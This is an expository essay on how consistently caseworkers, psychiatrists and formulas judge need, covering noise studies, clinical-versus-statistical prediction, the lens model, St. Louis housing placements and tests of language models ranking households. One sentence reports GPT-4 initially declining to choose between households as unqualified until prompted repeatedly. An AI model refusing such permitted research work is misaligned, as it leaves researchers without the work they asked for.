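Experts who conducted or watched whole interviews with real people did not agree much more than those who read short written descriptions. This comparison matters because written descriptions might exaggerate disagreement, since nobody can ask the mother a question. Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues (2019), in *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, studied people in Switzerland claiming disability benefits because of mental illness. One psychiatrist interviewed each claimant and three others watched the video. All four then separately estimated how much the person could still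 work, from 0 to 100%.

In the first study, of 30 claimants, the ICC for work suited to the person's limitations was 0.43. Five of the 30 got 0% from one psychiatrist and 100% from another. Yet the psychiatrists rated their certainty at about 7 out of 10. A second study, with 40 claimants and more intensive training for the psychiatrists, had an ICC of 0.44. None of its claimants got both 0% and 100% for this kind of work, and the share of pairs of ratings within 25 points of each other rose from 62% to 74%. That was still well short of what psychiatrists, lawyers and insurers had said in a survey they would accept.

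Agreement can be much higher when the questions are narrower. *CANFOR Portuguese version* tested a structured assessment of the care needs of forensic psychiatric patients, which records whether the person has no need, a met need or an unmet need in each area of life. Kappa between raters was above 0.8 in most areas, such as self-care (0.94) and money (0.86). Agreement between assessments of the same patients at two times was often much lower. For company (social contact), kappa was 0.86 between raters but 0.34 over time. The patients' needs or answers may have changed between assessments, so a low figure over time does not necessarily mean that the raters were careless. Two raters who agree on every area could still disagree about which patient should come first.

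### Noise and shared bias

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of inconsistency "noise", meaning unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. They distinguish several kinds. A worker may judge the same case differently on different days (occasion noise). One worker may be stricter than another with everybody (level noise). Two workers may also be equally strict overall but differ over particular cases, for example because one worries more about addiction and the other about age (pattern noise).

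In the Dutch study, Vial and colleagues asked workers at two agencies to read four descriptions of about 600 words, drawn from real cases, and rate the risk of future maltreatment as low, medium or high. The workers rated the same cases again at least three months later, when most said they did not remember their earlier answers. They agreed with their own earlier ratings somewhat more than with their colleagues' ratings, but far from perfectly. Gwet's coefficient for agreement with themselves was 0.66 at one agency and 0.79 at the other, compared with 0.56 and 0.59 for agreement with colleagues.

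Experience made little difference to how far workers agreed. Master's students, most of whom had never carried out a risk assessment, agreed with one another about as well as the professionals did. A fixed formula made a larger difference. When Vial and colleagues used one to combine the professionals' answers about individual risk factors, agreement between workers rose to 0.84 at one agency and 0.95 at the other. They suggest this is because the formula draws on many answers, so a disagreement about one of them rarely changes the result. Higher agreement does not show that the ratings are correct, since a formula that rated every family as high-risk would also produce perfect agreement.

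The Swiss disability study separates strictness from other kinds of noise. When psychiatrists in the first study judged whether claimants could do their last job, the variation in their scores (the variance) was 1,092. Of this, 414 came from differences between claimants, 263 from some psychiatrists being stricter than others, and 415 from everything else. The ICC was therefore 414/1,092, or 0.38. In the second study, strictness accounted for only 7% of the variation, down from 24%. But everything else accounted for 46%, and the ICC rose only to 0.47, a change too small to distinguish from chance. More training may have brought the strict and lenient psychiatrists closer together, though Kunz and colleagues did not assign it at random. The training did not clearly help psychiatrists agree on which claimants were more disabled.

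Strictness matters for housing because the agency combines many workers' clients into one list. If a worker is strict with all her clients, they stay in the same order relative to each other but rank lower on the combined list.

In *Noise*, bias is the average error across judges. Suppose the right score for a household is 60 and two workers give it 40 and 60. Their average is 50, so the bias is −10, and each score is 10 points from that average. The average squared error is 200 (400 for one worker and 0 for the other, divided by two). Half of it comes from bias (10²) and half from noise (10²). If both workers had given 40, there would be no noise, but the average squared error would be 400.

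Agreement between workers therefore cannot reveal a bias that they all share. If very ill people tend to play down their problems, every worker who relies on their answers will score them too low, and the workers will agree with each other. To measure this bias, researchers need to know the right score. They can measure noise without knowing it, but they still have to assume that a right score exists.

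### Is disagreement an error?

Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues (2026), in *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, describe a study in which 23 psychiatrists assessed the same fictional claimant with recurrent depression, using the same files and video. Eight found no impairment, ten found partial impairment and four found that the claimant could not work at all. The claimant's income would have depended mainly on which psychiatrist did the assessment.

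But some disagreement may be reasonable. *Decision making in child protection* (2020) notes that many cases are "gray", so even the most experienced and best-informed workers cannot tell what would be best. Zacka goes further and argues that there are several good ways to do front-line work and that an agency benefits from a mix of them, because colleagues who see the job differently remind each other of considerations they might otherwise neglect. For similar reasons, Gautschi recommends consulting several professionals in ambiguous cases and showing decision-makers where those professionals disagree.

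Averaging the workers' scores would hide this kind of disagreement. Among three of the households from the earlier example, A faces the greatest risk of returning to homelessness, B would gain most from the place, and C comes second on both. Two workers score them by risk and two by benefit.

| Household | Score from each risk-minded worker | Score from each benefit-minded worker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
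| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 |

C comes first, although none of the four workers would have chosen it. This may be an acceptable compromise, but a machine trained to reproduce the average would not judge need as any of these caseworkers does.

Still, Zacka's argument justifies having different kinds of caseworkers in an office better than it justifies the different decisions they make. An applicant usually deals with one worker, so someone assigned to an enforcer gains little from having a caregiver in the same office. Even if both workers are reasonable, which of them gets the file is a matter of luck. A case conference could reduce this problem by letting both have a say, if both attend.

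Researchers can start to tell error from a difference in values by asking the same worker to judge the same case twice. A worker who changes their mind without learning anything new is probably not applying a settled principle. The Dutch results suggest that at least some disagreement comes from this kind of inconsistency.

Missing information may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Improving Decisions in Child Protection Cases* suggests it as one possible reason professionals disagree about whether to remove a child. In the Swiss disability studies, Kunz and colleagues found that psychiatrists agreed more about claimants whose interviewers had asked more about their work. More facts would not necessarily have brought the psychiatrists closer together if they had differed only in their values.

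Researchers can also measure agreement on the facts separately from agreement on the conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, Kunz and colleagues compared claimants with the same overall rating for functional limitations and found that estimates of how much they could work ranged from 5% to 100%. This range may reflect disagreement about what the limitations mean for a person's ability to work, but it could also reflect differences between the claimants. The overall rating was an average of 13 items, so two claimants with the same average might have had quite different problems. The psychiatrists also disagreed about the limitations themselves, with an ICC of only 0.26.

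Real differences in values should also show up as a pattern in workers' decisions. A worker who believes in helping the most vulnerable should favor them in case after case, as some participants in the St. Louis experiment did once they saw predictions. So far, there is little evidence that such differences explain much of the disagreement among child protection workers. Studies that tried to explain these workers' decisions by their experience or psychological characteristics have mostly been inconclusive or accounted for only a small part of the variation.

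A case conference would be a good place to collect better evidence. Each member could score the cases privately before and after the discussion, and write down what changed their mind. A worker who moves Maria up after hearing about her insulin had been missing a fact, while one who moves her up because the director did may only be deferring. If a worker has heard everything, still puts B ahead of A, and does the same with similar households the following month, the disagreement is probably about what the service should be for.

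## Can a formula reproduce a caseworker's decisions?

A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while caseworkers often do not. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied replacing experts' judgements with formulas. Some studies measure how closely a formula can reproduce an expert's decisions, and others compare how often the formula and the expert are right. A formula that copies an expert imperfectly may still be more accurate than the expert.

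### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared predictions that experts made from information about a person with predictions from formulas fitted to earlier cases. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) recount in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* that Meehl reviewed 20 studies and concluded that the formulas did better. They also describe a later review of 136 studies in medicine and psychology, in which formulas were usually at least as accurate as people, though people did better in some studies.

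To fit such a formula, researchers have to know how the earlier cases turned out. A housing agency has no record of who was truly most in need, but it can fit a formula to its caseworkers' decisions instead. Psychologists call the result a model of the judge.

### Predicting a judge without explaining the judge

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, described how to build a formula that approximates a judge's ratings. A researcher gives the judge a set of profiles, each a list of numbers about one person, and collects a rating for each. The researcher then finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the numbers as close as possible to the ratings.

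One of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine facts about each, then rated them again several days later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88, while a weighted sum of the nine facts correlated with the judge's ratings at 0.95. The formula could come closer to the ratings than the judge's second attempt because it didn't introduce new slips, as the judge did. Another judge was harder to predict. Even after Hoffman allowed for that judge's inconsistency, the weighted sum didn't account for about 18% of the variation in the ratings.

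Experts often say that they look for patterns and don't just add things up. Hoffman discussed a psychologist who judged how sociable people were from eight personality scores. The psychologist said that some scores mattered mainly when they were extreme and that others worked in pairs. Hoffman built a formula to match this description, and it correlated with the psychologist's ratings at 0.88, while a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. This was only one psychologist, but the example shows that an expert's account of a complicated method is weak evidence that a simple formula will fail to predict the expert's judgments.

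A successful formula also does not show that the psychologist was adding up weighted scores. Hoffman pointed out that X + Y and √(X² + 2XY + Y²) always give the same number when X and Y are positive, so no one could tell from a judge's ratings which of them the judge was using. He called such models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures. A formula that reproduces a caseworker's decisions therefore may not reflect the caseworker's reasons.

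### When the copy is more accurate

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested whether a model of a judge could be more accurate than the judge. Goldberg used data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had read 11 personality test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how psychotic or neurotic each patient seemed. The patients already had diagnoses, so Goldberg could check the ratings against them.

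For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The average psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the average model's at 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models still did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

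The typical gain was small, and neither the psychologists nor their models were very accurate. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, which was better than a typical model, and modelling that average did not improve it. If several caseworkers can score each applicant separately, a service may therefore gain more from averaging their scores than from modelling one of them. Goldberg recommended models mainly where experts' time is scarce, as it is in most homeless services.

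A formula fitted to a judge's ratings removes the judge's random inconsistency but keeps the judge's bias. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, examined the same data and found that the psychologists gave too much weight to signs of illness compared with other information. A formula fitted to their ratings would make the same error consistently.

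### Do the expert's weights matter?

The psychologist Robyn Dawes questioned whether these models worked because they captured anything special about the experts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he described how he and a colleague replaced the experts' weights with random ones. They fixed only whether each fact raised or lowered the prediction, so that higher test scores, for instance, always counted in a student's favor. They made 10,000 such formulas for each of five data sets. They also tried putting the facts on a common scale and weighting them equally. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the truth.

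| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
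| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models of the judges beat the judges every time, but formulas with random weights did about as well as the models, and formulas with equal weights did better than both. So much of the models' success probably came from using a formula, and less from having learned the experts' priorities.

Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same facts usually put people in a similar order. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80, although the first counts Y twice as much as X and the second does the reverse. A service that cannot decide exactly how to weigh illness against time on the street will therefore usually get a similar ranking from any reasonable choice. For the same reason, a formula that predicts a caseworker's decisions fairly well is only weak evidence of the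 caseworker's priorities.

Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cited a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had noted did. The formula still depended on doctors to recognize those features.

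Dawes knew of one published exception, a 1976 study in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and the models of their judgments 72%. When a reanalysis rescaled the financial figures, most of the models were more accurate than the officers they modeled. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities did better than both the officers and the models, classifying 80% of the firms correctly.

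Simple formulas work well only when each fact counts in the same direction for everyone. Higher grades, for example, rarely make a student less promising. But some facts can suggest greater need in one person and less in another. Someone who calls a housing hotline every day may be desperate, or may just have a charged phone and a quiet place to call from, while someone in worse condition never calls. A formula that always adds points for calls will rank the person who doesn't call too low, but a caseworker who knows both people might not.

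### The lens model equation

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows when a judge should do better than a model of that judge. It starts with the recorded facts about each person and fits two weighted sums to them. One comes as close as possible to the judge's ratings, and the other comes as close as possible to the actual outcomes. The judge's accuracy is then:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

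- Accuracy is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It measures how predictable the world is from the recorded facts.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best predicts those ratings. It measures how predictable the judge is.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge weighs the facts much as the world does.
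- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave out, that is, between the part of the ratings that the facts do not predict and the part of the outcomes that they do not predict.

The derivation of the equation starts with ratings and outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Each rating is a weighted sum of the recorded facts plus a leftover. The weighted sums have a standard deviation of Rs and the leftovers have a standard deviation of √(1 − Rs²), because the squares of the two must add up to 1. The outcomes split in the same way, with Re in place of Rs. The method of fitting guarantees that neither set of leftovers correlates with the recorded facts, so the leftovers on one side cannot correlate with the weighted sums on the other. The correlation between ratings and outcomes is therefore G × Re × Rs, from the weighted sums, plus the second half of the equation, from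 the leftovers.

A model of the judge uses the judge's weighted sum and drops the leftover. Its accuracy is therefore G × Re.

Suppose a caseworker's ratings have an Rs of 0.8 and a G of 0.9, Re is 0.7, and C is 0. The caseworker's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.504. The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The model is more accurate because the unpredictable part of the caseworker's ratings lowers their accuracy by a fifth and adds no useful information.

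For the caseworker to do better than the formula, the leftovers have to add more than 0.126. With these numbers, the two square roots are about 0.714 and 0.6, and their product is about 0.43, so C must be more than 0.126 / 0.43, or about 0.29.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected such figures for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) Accuracy averaged 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the models of them. The table applies the equation to Karelaia and Hogarth's averages and to Goldberg's, and shows the C that a judge would need to match the model's accuracy.

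| | G | Re | Rs | Actual C | C needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented caseworker | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Goldberg's psychologists | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, all judges | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The last two rows are approximate because they combine averages from very different tasks. But experts come much closer than judges in general to the level they need.

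Rs measures how well a weighted sum reproduces a judge's judgments, and its average of 0.80 means the formulas were good but imperfect copies. In these studies the differences were mostly improvements, because the formulas largely left out the judges' inconsistencies. An agency that graded a formula only on how often it agreed with caseworkers would count such corrections as mistakes.

### C as a measure of contextual judgement

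C measures one form of contextual judgement. Suppose Maria's insulin has spoiled and her agency's form has no place to record it. Her caseworker knows about it and rates her need higher than a weighted sum of the recorded facts would. Maria then comes to more harm than those facts predicted. C is positive if the caseworker's departures from the weighted sum often turn out this way. If the departures are unrelated to what happens to people, C is 0 and they only make the caseworker less accurate.

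An erratic caseworker and a very perceptive one will both have low predictability (Rs), and only C distinguishes them.

Karelaia and Hogarth found a higher C where one would expect contextual knowledge to matter. It averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It averaged 0.13 where judges had to find or interpret the facts themselves, and 0.03 where researchers gave them the values. Yet models were more accurate on average than the judges in every category of task they examined.

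Kaufmann and Wittmann later analyzed 35 studies, leaving out those that let people learn from feedback, and also found that models did better on average. Two of the studies are fairly close to casework. In one, five social workers predicted which of 40 psychiatric patients would become violent within a week of admission, and modelling the social workers improved accuracy by 0.03. In the other, nine psychologists and nine case managers predicted violence among 33 prison inmates, and modelling them made no difference. These two studies had too few cases to show whether caseworkers have a C high enough to matter.

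Many of these studies also gave judges little chance to show their skill. Hoffman gave his judges only a fixed list of numbers, because he could not otherwise have worked out how they combined the information. Dawes claimed that no study had shown experts to be better than formulas when both had the same information in a form that could be coded. A caseworker who sees a man struggling to stand has more information than that. A low C among people reading lists of test scores is therefore weak evidence about people conducting interviews.

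C also has limits. Researchers need an outcome to calculate it, and it includes only insights that bear on that outcome. If the outcome is a return to a shelter, a caseworker who puts Maria first because her nights in the car are miserable may add nothing to C. C can also include skillful use of facts already on the form. For example, a caseworker may notice that two illnesses are far more dangerous together than apart, which a more flexible formula could learn too.

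Dawes also had a moral argument against letting experts make exceptions. Admitting a low-scoring applicant because of a special talent means rejecting a higher-scoring one, whose own talents nobody may have looked for. The same would be true if a caseworker moved one client up a housing list after a long conversation. But the argument applies only when experts make exceptions just for people they happen to know well, so a service with enough staff could meet it by looking equally closely at everyone near the cutoff.

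### What St. Louis caseworkers did

*Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) provides the best test of how well formulas reproduce placement decisions in homeless services. It uses records from St. Louis between 2007 and 2014, when the city's homeless services had no explicit formula for setting priorities and caseworkers relied more on their own judgement. The records cover 12,715 households entering the system for the first time, through 75 agencies. The researchers used 34 facts about each household, including age, sex, income, disability, previous residence and calls to the housing hotline, to predict which kind of help it received.

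They compared two kinds of predictive model, decision trees and boosted trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the head of the household is under 23, with each answer leading to another question or to a prediction. They limited these trees to four levels so that each resembled a rule of thumb a busy caseworker might use. Boosted trees combine many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. This lets the model capture far more complicated patterns, but no caseworker could apply it by hand.

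For each kind of help, Pokharel and colleagues fitted models to distinguish the households that received it from all the others. The table gives the AUC for households they kept out of the fitting. The figures for short trees are averages over ten trees.

| Kind of help | Households that received it | AUC of short trees | AUC of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homelessness prevention | 4,977 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
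| Emergency shelter | 4,441 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Transitional housing | 2,451 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Rapid re-housing | 846 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The short tree for transitional housing had roughly two rules. The first selected households headed by men with an income of $666.50 a month or less, if they had called the hotline before or the man was under 23. The second selected households headed by women under 19. One of the main rules in the emergency shelter tree applied to households headed by women who had made at least some calls relative to the time they had waited. It assigned them to a shelter unless they earned more than $1,826 a month and had come from an unsubsidized rental.

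Pokharel and colleagues concluded that caseworkers used simple rules for many households and departed from those rules consistently, since the boosted trees could predict most of what the short trees missed. They saw little arbitrariness in the decisions.

### Who gained from discretion

Pokharel and colleagues then treated the decisions that the short trees predicted incorrectly as the caseworkers' use of discretion. There were 3,065 of these, about a quarter of the 12,546 placements. The researchers concentrated on 688 households that were predicted to go to an emergency shelter but received transitional housing, which is more intensive, and 749 that were predicted to receive transitional housing but went to an emergency shelter.

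They measured vulnerability with a rough copy of the VI-SPDAT that they built from the available records. They measured benefit with an earlier statistical model's estimates of how much less likely each household was to return to homelessness after transitional housing than after emergency shelter. The caseworkers had never seen these estimates.

Pokharel and colleagues compared each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size, drawn from all the households for which the trees made the same prediction. Both groups were less vulnerable than the random ones. The 688 households that moved up to transitional housing stood to gain more from it than the random groups did. The 749 that moved down to a shelter would not clearly have gained more or less from transitional housing than the random groups, since their average gain fell at the 34th percentile of those groups.

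Pokharel and colleagues conclude from this that caseworkers made the standard choice for the most vulnerable households and used their discretion with the others, in ways that improved outcomes. The evidence supports the conclusion about the most vulnerable households. It is much weaker for the others, because caseworkers who were good at judging who would benefit should have moved down the households with the least to gain, and the 749 they moved down were close to a random selection.

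The gains in the first group are also weak evidence of contextual knowledge. The statistical model estimated each household's benefit from its recorded characteristics. If the households that moved up had higher estimates, they must have differed from the others in those characteristics, and a more detailed formula could have picked them out too. The caseworkers may well have known important things that no one wrote down, but this comparison could not detect them.

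### Judgement or eligibility?

Admission rules may be a simpler explanation for at least some of the predictability. A program may accept only men, only young people, or only households below a certain income. A caseworker who sends a man to a program for men is following an admission rule, not judging his need. The short trees relied heavily on sex, age and income, which are the kinds of facts such rules use. Pokharel and colleagues suggested that men may have had priority for transitional housing because they more often had problems such as addiction or disability. That is possible, but their analysis does not separate this explanation from admission rules.

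Such rules alone could produce a high AUC, as an invented city shows. It has 100 homeless households, half headed by men and half by women, and one transitional program with 30 places. The program accepts only households headed by men and chooses among them by lottery. A formula based only on the sex of the head of household ranks every housed household above the 50 headed by women and ties it with the 20 headed by men who lost the lottery. The AUC is (30 × 50 + ½ × 30 × 20) / (30 × 70), or about 0.86. If an income limit leaves only 35 of the households headed by men eligible, a formula based on both rules has an AUC of about 0.96. These figures are close to the 0.87 and 0.94 for transitional housing in St. Louis, even though nobody in the invented city judged anyone's need.

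The choice of comparison group could also have raised the AUC. The emergency shelter models had to distinguish households that went to a shelter from all the others, and about 39% of all households received homelessness prevention. Families that need help keeping their homes don't compete for shelter beds with families that have nowhere to sleep, so the two groups are easy to tell apart.

One of the 34 facts was the number of days between a household's first call and its placement. A formula used to decide the placement could not include this number, because nobody knows it until the placement happens. If shelters usually took people within a day and transitional programs took weeks, the wait would partly reveal where the household was placed.

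These problems may explain why placements in St. Louis look so predictable even though the Swiss child protection professionals agreed so poorly about the same written cases. The Swiss professionals had no vacancy list or admission rule to guide them, while in St. Louis vacancies and admission rules may have settled much of the decision before a caseworker formed an opinion. The St. Louis records also can't be used to measure agreement between caseworkers directly, because they don't show two workers independently placing the same household.

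The definition of discretion has a similar weakness. No caseworker in St. Louis had seen the trees, so none was deliberately departing from them. Some of the 749 households that went to a shelter may have gone there because the transitional programs were full that week, or because they turned down a place in one. The amount of discretion measured also depends on how many levels the trees have. If Pokharel and colleagues had allowed more, the trees would probably have predicted more of the placements, and some of what they called discretion would have counted as following a rule.

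The St. Louis records include eligibility determinations and the dates on which households entered and left each program, so researchers may be able to test these explanations. They could keep only households that were eligible for both emergency shelter and transitional housing at a time when both had room, leave out the waiting time, and refit the models. If the AUC stayed near 0.9, the recorded facts would account for most of the caseworkers' choices. If it fell close to 0.5, the caseworkers might have been choosing almost at random or responding to unrecorded facts. Researchers would then have to compare the unexplained part of the placements with what later happened to the households, as C does.

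## Do language models rank people as caseworkers do?

The formulas fitted to St. Louis caseworkers' decisions could use only facts that someone had recorded as numbers or categories. A language model can also read case notes or a client's own account, so it could in principle take Maria's spoiled insulin into account even if no form asks about it. It also doesn't need a file of past decisions, so a caseworker could ask a chatbot who should come first. Pokharel and colleagues tested this in *Street-Level AI* and call it "vibe prioritization", after "vibe coding", in which people let a model write software with little checking.

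### Ten pairs of households

The first test used the ten pairs of St. Louis households that Kube and colleagues had shown to lay people. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose which household in each pair should get transitional housing instead of emergency shelter. The prompt described both services but did not specify whether to favor the most vulnerable household or the one likely to do best. Each model answered ten times for every pair under each of four conditions.

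| Condition | What the model had when it chose |
|---|---|
| No prediction | Facts about each household, such as income and disability |
| Only prediction | Each household's chance of needing services again (low, medium or high) with each type of help |
| Shared prediction | Both the facts and the predictions |
| Prediction first | The facts, plus a prediction that the model had just made itself |

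When the models had only the facts, their choices followed no clear principle. A model usually answered the same pair the same way each time, but it favored the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the one with the better predicted outcome in others. With only the predictions, every model was highly consistent. Seven of the eight mostly chose the household with the better predicted outcome, while GPT-3.5 chose it 6% of the time. When the models had both kinds of information, all but one moved towards the choices they had made with only the predictions.

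Pokharel and colleagues describe the models as qualitatively similar to the lay participants because both behaved in much the same way. But the participants were more evenly divided, while seven of the eight models favored outcomes. Most of the models therefore tended not to follow the vulnerability-first principle that caseworkers were supposed to apply. Instructing the models to put vulnerability first might have changed this, but the test did not do so.

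Seeing predictions apparently led some of the people to focus more on outcomes, but making a prediction first had no such effect on the language models. The comparison is inexact because the people saw a statistical model's predictions, while the language models made their own.

The ten pairs had been online since the original experiment, so they may have been in the training data of some of the models. GPT-4 at first responded that it was unqualified to choose, and it gave answers only after repeated prompting.

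### Turning pairs into a ranking

A housing agency needs an order for its whole list. For their second test, Pokharel and colleagues used real questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people whom St. Louis homeless services assessed between 2021 and 2024. The answers were confidential, so the researchers could not send them to a company's servers. They ran two small models on their own computers instead, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training.)

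Language models rank long lists unreliably, so the researchers asked them about two households at a time. The 698 families make 243,253 possible pairs. To keep the work manageable, the researchers included each pair with a probability of 0.4, which gave about 97,000 family comparisons per run.

They combined the answers using Rank Centrality, a method that Negahban, Oh and Shah published in 2017. It scores each household by the share of time an imaginary walker would spend there in the long run. At each step, the walker moves to a household that beat the current one in a comparison, and is more likely to move to one that beat it more often. Beating a high-scoring household therefore raises a score more than beating a low-scoring one.

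Suppose a model compares each pair of three invented households, A, B and C, four times. It chooses A over B, A over C, and B over C three times each. The table gives the chance of each move.

| Walker is at | Moves to A | Moves to B | Moves to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 3/4 | – | 1/4 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |

A lost once to B and once to C, so the walker moves from A to B or C with equal probability. B lost three times to A and once to C, so the walker moves from B to A three times out of four. In the long run, the walker spends 7/18 of the time at A, 6/18 at B and 5/18 at C, so the ranking is A, B, C. These shares stay the same from one step to the next. For example, three quarters of B's 6/18 and half of C's 5/18 move to A, which adds up to A's 7/18.

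### Two runs, two different lists

Pokharel and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice with each model, then compared the resulting lists with each other and with the households' VI-SPDAT scores. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Comparison | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's first and second lists | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek's first and second lists | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
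| Llama's two lists with the VI-SPDAT | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek's two lists with the VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A family near the top of Llama's first list could easily be near the bottom of its second. DeepSeek's two lists of young people were almost unrelated. St. Louis used a second official score, the Risk/Medical Frailty Score, whose correlations with the models' lists ranged from −0.03 to 0.16.

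Inconsistency alone does not explain why the models disagreed with the VI-SPDAT. If a model's repeated rankings of the same people correlate at 0.25, they could still correlate with a stable score at up to about 0.5, the square root of 0.25. Llama's rankings of single adults had a slightly negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT.

The correlations may be low partly because the prompt asked which household should get transitional housing, while the VI-SPDAT is supposed to measure vulnerability. A model could reasonably give the place to whichever household would do best there and still disagree with the score. The low correlations therefore do not show that the models were bad at recognizing vulnerable households.

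The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each list to see which questionnaire answers influenced it most. The most influential answers differed from run to run. For families, sleeping in a car slightly influenced Llama's first list in one direction and more strongly influenced its second in the opposite direction. Unanswered questions were often among the most influential. These estimates are rough because some answers were rare, so a few households could have had a large effect. Still, they provide no evidence that the models weighed the same considerations in each run, so the models are unlikely to have weighed them as a caseworker would.

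### Predicting who got help

Pokharel and colleagues then tested how well each ranking predicted which households received rapid re-housing, transitional housing or permanent supportive housing. The table gives the AUC.

| Ranking | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Risk/Medical Frailty Score | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Llama, two lists | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.53 |
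| DeepSeek, two lists | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.51 |

For single adults, the VI-SPDAT did best and Llama came second. For families and young people, every ranking was close to chance.

Only 68 single adults received one of these services, so the figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.62 to 0.76 for the VI-SPDAT and 0.55 to 0.70 for Llama's better list. The VI-SPDAT also had an advantage because caseworkers were supposed to consider it when making the decisions it was used to predict. Receipt of help is a poor record of anyone's judgement, because a household could get a place only if a suitable one was free.

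Llama's rankings of single adults tended slightly toward the reverse of the VI-SPDAT's, yet both predicted better than chance who would get help. That could happen if the two reflected different facts that affected placements, but Pokharel and colleagues do not explore this possibility.

### Circular choices

A year later, the same researchers (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) asked in *Can LLMs Rank?* how an agency could tell whether a model's choices were consistent enough to produce a ranking worth using.

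They looked for circular triads, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking of the three can match all of these choices. Rank Centrality will still produce a ranking from them, and nobody looking at that ranking would see the contradiction.

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced the coefficient of consistency in 1940 to measure how common such contradictions are. It equals 1 − T / T_max, where T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number possible. A coefficient of 1 means there are no circular triads. For n households, T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even.

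Take five households, A to E. A beats all the others, and B beats C, D and E. Among the last three, C beats D, D beats E, and E beats C.

The circular triads can be counted from each household's number of wins. In any group of three that isn't circular, one household beats the other two. A household with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 groups, which is 6 for A, 3 for B and 0 for each of the rest. Five households make ten groups of three, and nine of these are not circular, so there is one circular triad. With n = 5, T_max is 5 × 24/24 = 5, and the coefficient is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

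On a long list, the coefficient is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of groups of three that are circular. Choosing by coin flip makes a quarter of the groups circular on average, which gives a coefficient of about 0. A coefficient of 0.9 means that about one group in 40 is circular.

The 2026 study separately measures agreement between runs using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.9 means the lists agree on 95% of pairs.

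A machine can do well on either measure and badly on the other. If it shuffles the households at random and answers every question from the shuffled list, its choices contain no circular triads, but each run starts with a new shuffle and produces an unrelated list. Another machine might always choose C over D, D over E, and E over C. Those choices form a circular triad, but they are the same in every run, so the machine's lists can be identical.

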